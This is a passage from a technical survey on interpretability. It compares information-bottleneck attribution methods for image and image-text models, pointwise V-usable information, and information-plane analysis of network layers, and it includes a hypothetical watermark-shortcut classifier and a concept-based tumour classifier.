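### Adding noise to one layer

VIBI applies the bottleneck to the input and trains a new predictor. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) instead put the bottleneck inside the network they want to explain and leave all its weights unchanged. They replace each value R in one layer with

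Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as R has over many images. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The noise is deliberate and, as in networks with noise in every layer, it makes the information finite wherever λ is below 1.

The information that Z keeps about R is the average of D[p(z|r) ‖ p(z)]. Calculating p(z) would require an integral over everything the layer might produce, so Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution q(z), in which all values are Gaussian and independent. The exact relation is

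I(R;Z) = average of D[p(z|r) ‖ q(z)] − D[p(z) ‖ q(z)].

The last term is never negative, so the first term is an upper bound. It overestimates the information when, for example, neighbouring values repeat one another. For a single value that lies r standard deviations from its mean, it comes to

log₂[1/(1 − λ)] + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] / (2 ln 2) bits.

| λ | Value at its mean (r = 0) | Value two standard deviations away (r = 2) |
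|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |
| 0.993 | 6.44 bits | 9.28 bits |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The method then chooses λ for every value in the layer so as to minimise

cross-entropy + β · (upper bound on the information).

The first term keeps the network's answer correct, and the second adds noise wherever it has little effect on the answer. To draw the heat map, Schulz and colleagues add up the remaining bits over all channels at each position and enlarge the result to the size of the image. In one example, the faces of two monkeys kept up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree kept close to zero.

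There are two ways to find λ. The per-image version starts at λ = 0.993, where the noise has almost no effect, and takes ten optimisation steps for each image. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so one heat map needs 100 runs of the network. A slight blur on λ prevents a grid pattern that arises because some layers skip part of their input. The trained version, called the readout bottleneck, uses a second network that predicts λ from the outputs of several layers. Once trained on the whole training set, this second network produces a map without further optimisation.

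### Degraded images and bounding boxes

No one knows the correct heat map for an image, so Schulz and colleagues used indirect tests on two ImageNet classifiers. In the degradation test, they divided each image into tiles and replaced them one at a time with a constant value, once starting from the highest-scoring tile and once from the lowest. With a good map, the probability of the correct class falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two probability curves, and a random map scores 0.

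The other test uses boxes that people drew around the object in 11,849 images. If a box contains n pixels, an attribution method's score is the share of its n highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the box.

| Test | Per-image version | Trained version | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.536 | 0.565 |
| Degradation, ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.536 | 0.577 |
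| Degradation, VGG16, 8 × 8 tiles | 0.582 | 0.490 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, VGG16, 14 × 14 tiles | 0.585 | 0.536 | 0.576 |
| Boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.484 | 0.468 |
| Boxes, VGG16 | 0.593 | 0.437 | 0.441 |

The per-image version has a small lead in most of the degradation tests and a large one in the box tests. The small lead is not very convincing, because Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the degradation score and used the recommended settings for the other methods. The box test avoids this bias but measures something slightly different. As Schulz and colleagues note, a network might recognise a locomotive by the tracks, and an accurate map would then score badly for highlighting them.

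### What the bits depend on

Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing images and models, but the number of bits depends on β. In ResNet-50, raising β tenfold cut the estimated information per value from 0.248 to 0.098, while accuracy barely changed (100% and 98.4%). Another tenfold increase cut the estimate to 0.019 and accuracy to 42.7%. The layer, the Gaussian noise and the reference distribution q also matter; later layers, for example, have a coarser grid and give blurrier maps. Comparisons in bits are therefore meaningful only when all these choices are the same.

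Adding the bottleneck's noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%, because the optimisation uses the correct label and can remove evidence against it. For an image that the network got wrong, the map therefore shows what could have supported the right answer and does not explain the mistake. The trained version predicts λ without the label, and its accuracy at the same β was 66.0%. Unlike L2X's predictor, ResNet-50 can't learn a code, because its weights are fixed, but some information about the label still enters through the per-image choice of λ.

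Unlike most heat-map methods, this one guarantees that if a region has zero bits, the network can reach its answer without it. The network may still have used that region in its original, noise-free run. If a photograph shows two dogs, either may be enough for the answer "dog", and the optimisation may fill one of them with noise. Maps of the same image can also vary slightly between runs, because the noise is random.

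Some heat maps look convincing but hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checking for this by replacing the weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and seeing whether the map changes. When Schulz and colleagues ran the check on 200 images, randomising the last layer alone lowered the similarity between the old and new bottleneck attribution maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The maps from two established methods, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even when much of the network was random. The per-image version of bottleneck attribution passes this check. The result for the trained version means little, because the group did not retrain the second network after randomising the first. A map can pass and still be inaccurate, because the check tests only whether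 the map depends on the weights.

### Image-text models

Later versions of bottleneck attribution mostly concern CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. CLIP has no fixed set of classes to serve as the output, so Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use each half of a pair to explain the other. Their method, M2IB, adds as much noise to the image side as it can while the result still fits the caption, and does the same for the text. They tested it on a CLIP model whose image half is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also applied it to pairs from six kinds of data, but only with illustrative examples. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), which builds on the same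 literature, is about controlling the flow of information in vision transformers themselves.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, criticize these methods for producing scores that vary randomly between runs, depend on β and can never be negative. In one of their examples, M2IB highlights a cat's face although the text is about a dog. Their method, NIB, multiplies all values in a layer by a single number λ and lets the noise shrink to zero, which makes the result deterministic. It also identifies features that count against the match. They report average improvements of 9% for images and 58.83% for texts.

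With this solution, the scores lose their original meaning as a finite number of bits. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the information is proportional to λ²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so for any λ above zero the bound grows without limit as σ² approaches zero.

Mismatched pairs cause a different problem. In one large video collection, more than half of the captions did not fit their clips. If a caption describes something that isn't in the image, a method that must preserve the match will still highlight some region. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call this a forced explanation. Their method predicts a noise level for each pair and relaxes the matching requirement when that level is high. On images with known object regions, they measured how much the highlighted area overlaps the true region, with 100 meaning perfect overlap.

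| Caption | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Selective (one of two kinds of mismatch) | 11.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| Altered (the other kind) | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

TIB has the highest overlap for every kind of caption, but even its best value is low. NIB scores below M2IB here, although Zhu and colleagues measured improvements with other tests, so the ranking of these methods depends heavily on the evaluation method.

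## What an information plane shows and what a single-prediction explanation shows

Mutual information is an average, and an average can hide large differences between inputs. The definition of I(X;T) sums over all pairs of inputs and layer outputs. Grouping the terms by input gives

I(X;T) = Σ p(x) D[p(t|x) ‖ p(t)],

so the horizontal coordinate of the information plane is the average, over inputs, of a Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one input x, the divergence measures how much the layer's output for x differs from its output in general. In a noise-free layer each input has a single code t, and the divergence is log₂ [1/p(t)]. An input with a rare code therefore has many bits, and an input that shares its code with many others has few.

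### Two networks at the same point

Suppose two networks process the four pictures, where a and b show cats and c and d show dogs. A layer of network A gives each cat its own code and both dogs the same code. The corresponding layer of network B gives each dog its own code and both cats the same code.

| Picture | Network A (a / b / cd) | Network B (ab / c / d) |
|---|---|---|
| a (cat) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
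| b (cat) | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| c (dog) | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| d (dog) | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Average, I(X;T) | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

Both layers also contain the full bit of information about the label, so both are at (1.5, 1). If both started at (2, 1), their paths during training could also be identical. But only network B's layer could be reused to tell the two dogs apart.

How the mutual information is divided among inputs depends on the formula. The entropy difference H(T) − H(T|X=x) has the same average as the divergence, but in this example it is 1.5 bits for every picture in both networks. Conklin and colleagues average a term of this kind over tokens in their study of language models, so their per-token values would mean something different from the values in the table.

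Splitting the average into one term per input also doesn't solve the problem of infinite or constant information. If a layer gives each of N equally likely inputs its own output, every input has log₂ N bits, so the values don't distinguish one input from another. With bins, an input whose bin contains m of the N inputs has log₂(N/m) bits, which measures how crowded the layer's outputs are around that input's output.

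Even a reliable value for one image would not show which part of the image matters. Bottleneck attribution shows this by dividing a similar divergence among the image's positions.

In *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Davis, Bhatt and colleagues tried to get both global and single-prediction explanations from one calculation. They estimated the mutual information between connected neurons, multiplied the values along each path from an input feature to an output, and added up the results. Mutual information is an average over samples, so it gives only a global explanation. To explain the prediction for a single image, they used that image's log ratio instead of the average and drew a heat map.

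Their evidence for the feature scores is weak. They compared the scores with raw mutual information using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic runs from 0 for identical samples to 1 for samples that do not overlap. The statistic was 1.0 for their method, 0.75 for SHAP and 0.25 for integrated gradients, another established method. They concluded that their scores matched best, but a higher statistic usually means a worse match, which would make theirs the worst of the three.

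### Information measured for each example

A better-developed measure for single examples builds on V-information, the information that a given family of models can use. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a pointwise version:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

Here y is the correct label, g′ is a model trained on the inputs, and g is the same kind of model trained with an empty input, so that it learns only how common each label is. With two equally common labels, an example's value is 0.85 bits if g′ gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and −2.3 bits if that probability is 10%. The average over the data is the V-information, which can't be negative, although the value for a single example can be.

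Low scores helped to find labelling errors. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." is marked ungrammatical and scores −3.5 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged this label and some others among the ten lowest-scoring sentences to be mistakes. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA.

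The same calculation can test what a model could exploit in a dataset. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, the average was 1.19 bits with the full text and 1.13 bits with the words shuffled. It was still 0.57 bits with only the second sentence, even though judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both. In a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, the full text provided 0.72 bits about the label, and 50 potentially offensive words alone provided 0.49 bits.

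PVI measures how hard an example is for a kind of model, given the rest of the data, so the same sentence can have different values in a set of film reviews and a set of restaurant reviews. It doesn't explain why a particular model gave its output. Later work has mostly used PVI to measure difficulty. *Data Checklist* (2024) builds unit tests for datasets from it, and *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) estimates it by prompting a language model.

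Two other measures combine single examples with the layers of a network, which brings them closer to the information plane. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, looked for questions that a given passage cannot answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. Apply the language model's final output step to each layer, so that every layer predicts the next token.
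2. Measure how well each layer predicts the words of the question, with and without the passage.
3. Add up the differences over all layers.

One of Kim and colleagues' passages is about a fish named Asta. It contains the answer to "What was the name of the fish?" but not to "Were they excited?" When the model was asked whether each question was answerable, the last layer had 0.3 bits for both, while the sum over all layers was 0.2 bits for the answerable question and −0.4 for the unanswerable one. The values for individual layers did not rise or fall steadily with depth. They report that the sum detects unanswerable questions better than existing methods.

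Scores are comparable only under the same prompt. Without any instruction, the model answered the question about the name correctly with a score of −6.8, but with an open-ended instruction it failed on the unanswerable question with a higher score of −1.4. The score is also only indirect evidence about whether the passage contains the answer, because it measures how well the passage predicts the question.

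The other measure is pointwise sliced mutual information. It projects a layer's output onto random directions, measures the information about the label in each, and averages over the directions separately for each example. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) uses it to predict which training examples a model will memorise.

*Curse of Slicing* (2025) calls sliced mutual information a deceptive measure of dependence. It can mislead, for example, when one of 100 neurons holds the label and the other 99 hold unrelated noise of the same variance. The label then accounts for only about 1% of the variance in a typical random direction, so the sliced mutual information is close to zero even though the layer's activations determine the label exactly.

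### Comparing the two kinds of explanation

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, sort explanations into three kinds:

- An instance-wise explanation is another representation of one input, no larger than the input, that helps a user to understand the output. L2X is an example.
- A model explanation is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the network.
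- An information-flow explanation consists of two probability rules for each layer, one from the input to the layer and one from the layer to the output. It aims to explain why training arrived at a particular function.

They classify L2X as local, because it concerns the network's behaviour near one input, and the bottleneck studies as global. They add that the three kinds complement one another. Their table also lists the 2017 information-plane experiment as independent of the type of model and L2X as dependent on it. These labels seem to be reversed, because L2X needs only a model's outputs, whereas the plane needs access to its hidden layers.

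| | Information plane | Explanation of one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does training change what a layer keeps? | Why did the model give this output? |
| Unit | A whole layer, averaged over inputs | Words, pixels or patches of one input |
| What must be known | The distribution of inputs and labels, or a large sample, and the layer's outputs at many epochs | The input and the trained model |
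| Audience | Machine-learning experts | Users of the model |
| Ways to detect an error | Exact counts, other bin sizes, random or shuffled controls | Removing the highlighted part, randomising the weights |

Some entries are less clear-cut than they look in the table. L2X also needs other inputs to train its selector, and bottleneck attribution needs them to set the noise. The difference in audience comes from Geiger, who groups the plane with research tools such as the lottery ticket hypothesis, a theory about small parts of a network that train well alone. But engineers also use heat maps to find faults.

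The audience matters most when someone is entitled to an explanation. Huang and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which they interpret as giving people the right to know how a model reached its decision. A rejected loan applicant would learn nothing about their own rejection from the average information in a layer.

Errors are easier to detect in an explanation of one prediction than in an information plane, because anyone with the model can change the input and run the model again. Huang and colleagues instead propose that an explanation is valid if people rank it highly enough. This is risky, because people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but usually not whether it accurately describes the network.

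A researcher using whole-layer measures first has to rule out measurement errors. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained layers with random ones, and also shuffled their decoder's targets so that they no longer matched the layer's outputs. This control measures how much the decoder can fit when the targets are unrelated to the outputs. Testing a causal claim also requires retraining the network under changed conditions.

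### A classifier that relies on a watermark

The practical difference is easiest to see with a specific fault. The following case is hypothetical, and its conclusions come from reasoning, not from a reported experiment.

Half the photographs in a collection show horses. Every horse photograph comes from one agency and has its watermark in the corner, while no other photograph has a watermark. Two classifiers learn to recognise horses from this collection. The last hidden layer of the first classifier records only whether there is a watermark, and the last hidden layer of the second records only whether there is a horse. The table gives each layer's coordinates in the information plane, with I(X;T) first.

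| Photographs used for the measurement | Watermark detector | Horse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Watermarks removed | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Watermarks on a random half | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

On the original collection, the plane can't distinguish the classifiers, and the faulty one sits at the ideal corner of the IB bound. Held-out photographs from the same collection don't help, because they have the same watermarks. The plane reveals the fault only on photographs where the watermark no longer predicts the label, and an engineer would normally prepare such photographs only after suspecting the watermark.

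With bottleneck attribution, the engineer could form that suspicion from a single horse photograph. The method adds noise wherever the classifier doesn't need the information, so the watermark detector's heat map would be bright in the corner and dark over the horse. The engineer could then remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes.

The map could still fail to show the fault in a classifier that uses both clues, because the optimisation may keep the horse and cover the watermark with noise. In a photograph without a horse, the evidence is the absence of a watermark, and a bright patch over an empty corner is hard to interpret. One map also doesn't show how many predictions depend on the watermark.

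L2X might select the horse even for the pure watermark detector. It selects features that predict the model's output across the data, and in this collection the horse predicts that output as well as the watermark does. Giving the original classifier only the selected patches would expose the error, because the classifier would output "no horse" without a watermark.

PVI would provide evidence about the data. An engineer who trained a model on the corners alone would find that they contain the full bit of information about the label. This would show that a classifier could take the shortcut, but not that this one did. If the collection also contained a few horses without watermarks, their low PVI would make them stand out. For example, if a model gave one of them a 1% probability of being a horse, its PVI would be −5.6 bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest applying their method to filtered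 images, but their experiments used only text.

### The case for whole-network measures, and the case against

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the two coordinates of the plane "order parameters". The term comes from physics, where a few numbers can describe a system with very many parts, as magnetisation describes a piece of iron without listing its atoms. The analogy suits their finding that networks with unrelated weights followed nearly the same path through the plane. If neurons have no fixed roles across networks, a theory of training needs quantities that do not depend on individual neurons. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) also uses the term but calls the order parameters "coarse".

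Conklin and colleagues make a similar argument for language models. They write that large distributed systems are "difficult to understand as a function of their parts alone", and prefer to study a whole model instead of its individual circuits or neurons. A whole-model measure also allows comparisons between models that have no parts in common. Even a perfect explanation of one prediction doesn't show how training produced the model or how it differs from another.

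The main objection is that two numbers per layer don't identify any features or show how to repair the network, such as which data to collect or which weights to change. If a layer of a medical classifier moves to the left in the plane, its developers can't tell whether it has discarded camera noise or the signs of a rare disease. The loss of those signs is particularly hard to notice because a rare disease contributes little to any average.

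Conklin and colleagues promise "actionable insights", but they show only a correlation between their measures and benchmark scores. Someone might use this correlation to choose between models, but couldn't learn from it how to fix one.

The comparison with physics also has a weakness. Magnetisation is useful because other properties of the iron depend on it in known ways. The corresponding claim for the information plane was that compression determines generalisation, but in the experiments some networks generalised with compression and others without it.

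The information measures that researchers have used to modify networks are more specific than the information plane. In two small networks, Davis and colleagues removed connections that carried little information, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures how much usable information each layer of a language model has about an answer given in the context, and uses the results to decide which layers to strengthen. Both studies measure information in a specific part of the network, a connection or a layer, and the language-model study also specifies what information should be there.

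### Using both on one model

Some models have a layer of named concepts between the input and the prediction, so researchers can apply both kinds of explanation to the same layer. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) used the information plane to compare designs for such a layer. During training, the layer tended to lose information about the input when each concept was a single number, but the information kept rising when each concept was a vector. This difference could explain why the models with vectors were accurate on both the concepts and the final predictions.

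In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added explanations of single cases. Their model classifies children's brain tumours from microscope slides, using concepts such as dead tissue and the number of dividing cells. They trained and tested it on 199 slides from 196 patients. In the information plane, the layers that represented each concept as a vector moved towards the position of a comparable model without concepts. The versions that used a single number for each concept stayed close to zero information about the diagnosis and scored 0.37 for classification, compared with 0.75 for the vector version, where 1 is perfect.

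For one correctly classified slide, Wang and colleagues compared the six most influential concepts with the reasoning of an independent neuropathologist. Five agreed. For the sixth, cell division, the model gave a high level a probability of only 2%, although the pathology report recorded six dividing cells in ten microscope fields. The information plane could not have revealed this error, because it averages over all slides and does not separate the concepts.

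The concept-by-concept account is also incomplete, because each concept's vector carries information that the concept's name does not describe. The designers allowed this to keep the model accurate. The low score of the single-number version suggests that the diagnosis depends heavily on this extra information. Agreement with the neuropathologist therefore doesn't show that the model reached its diagnosis through the named concepts. A more direct test would change a concept's value while keeping the extra information fixed, and check whether the diagnosis changes.
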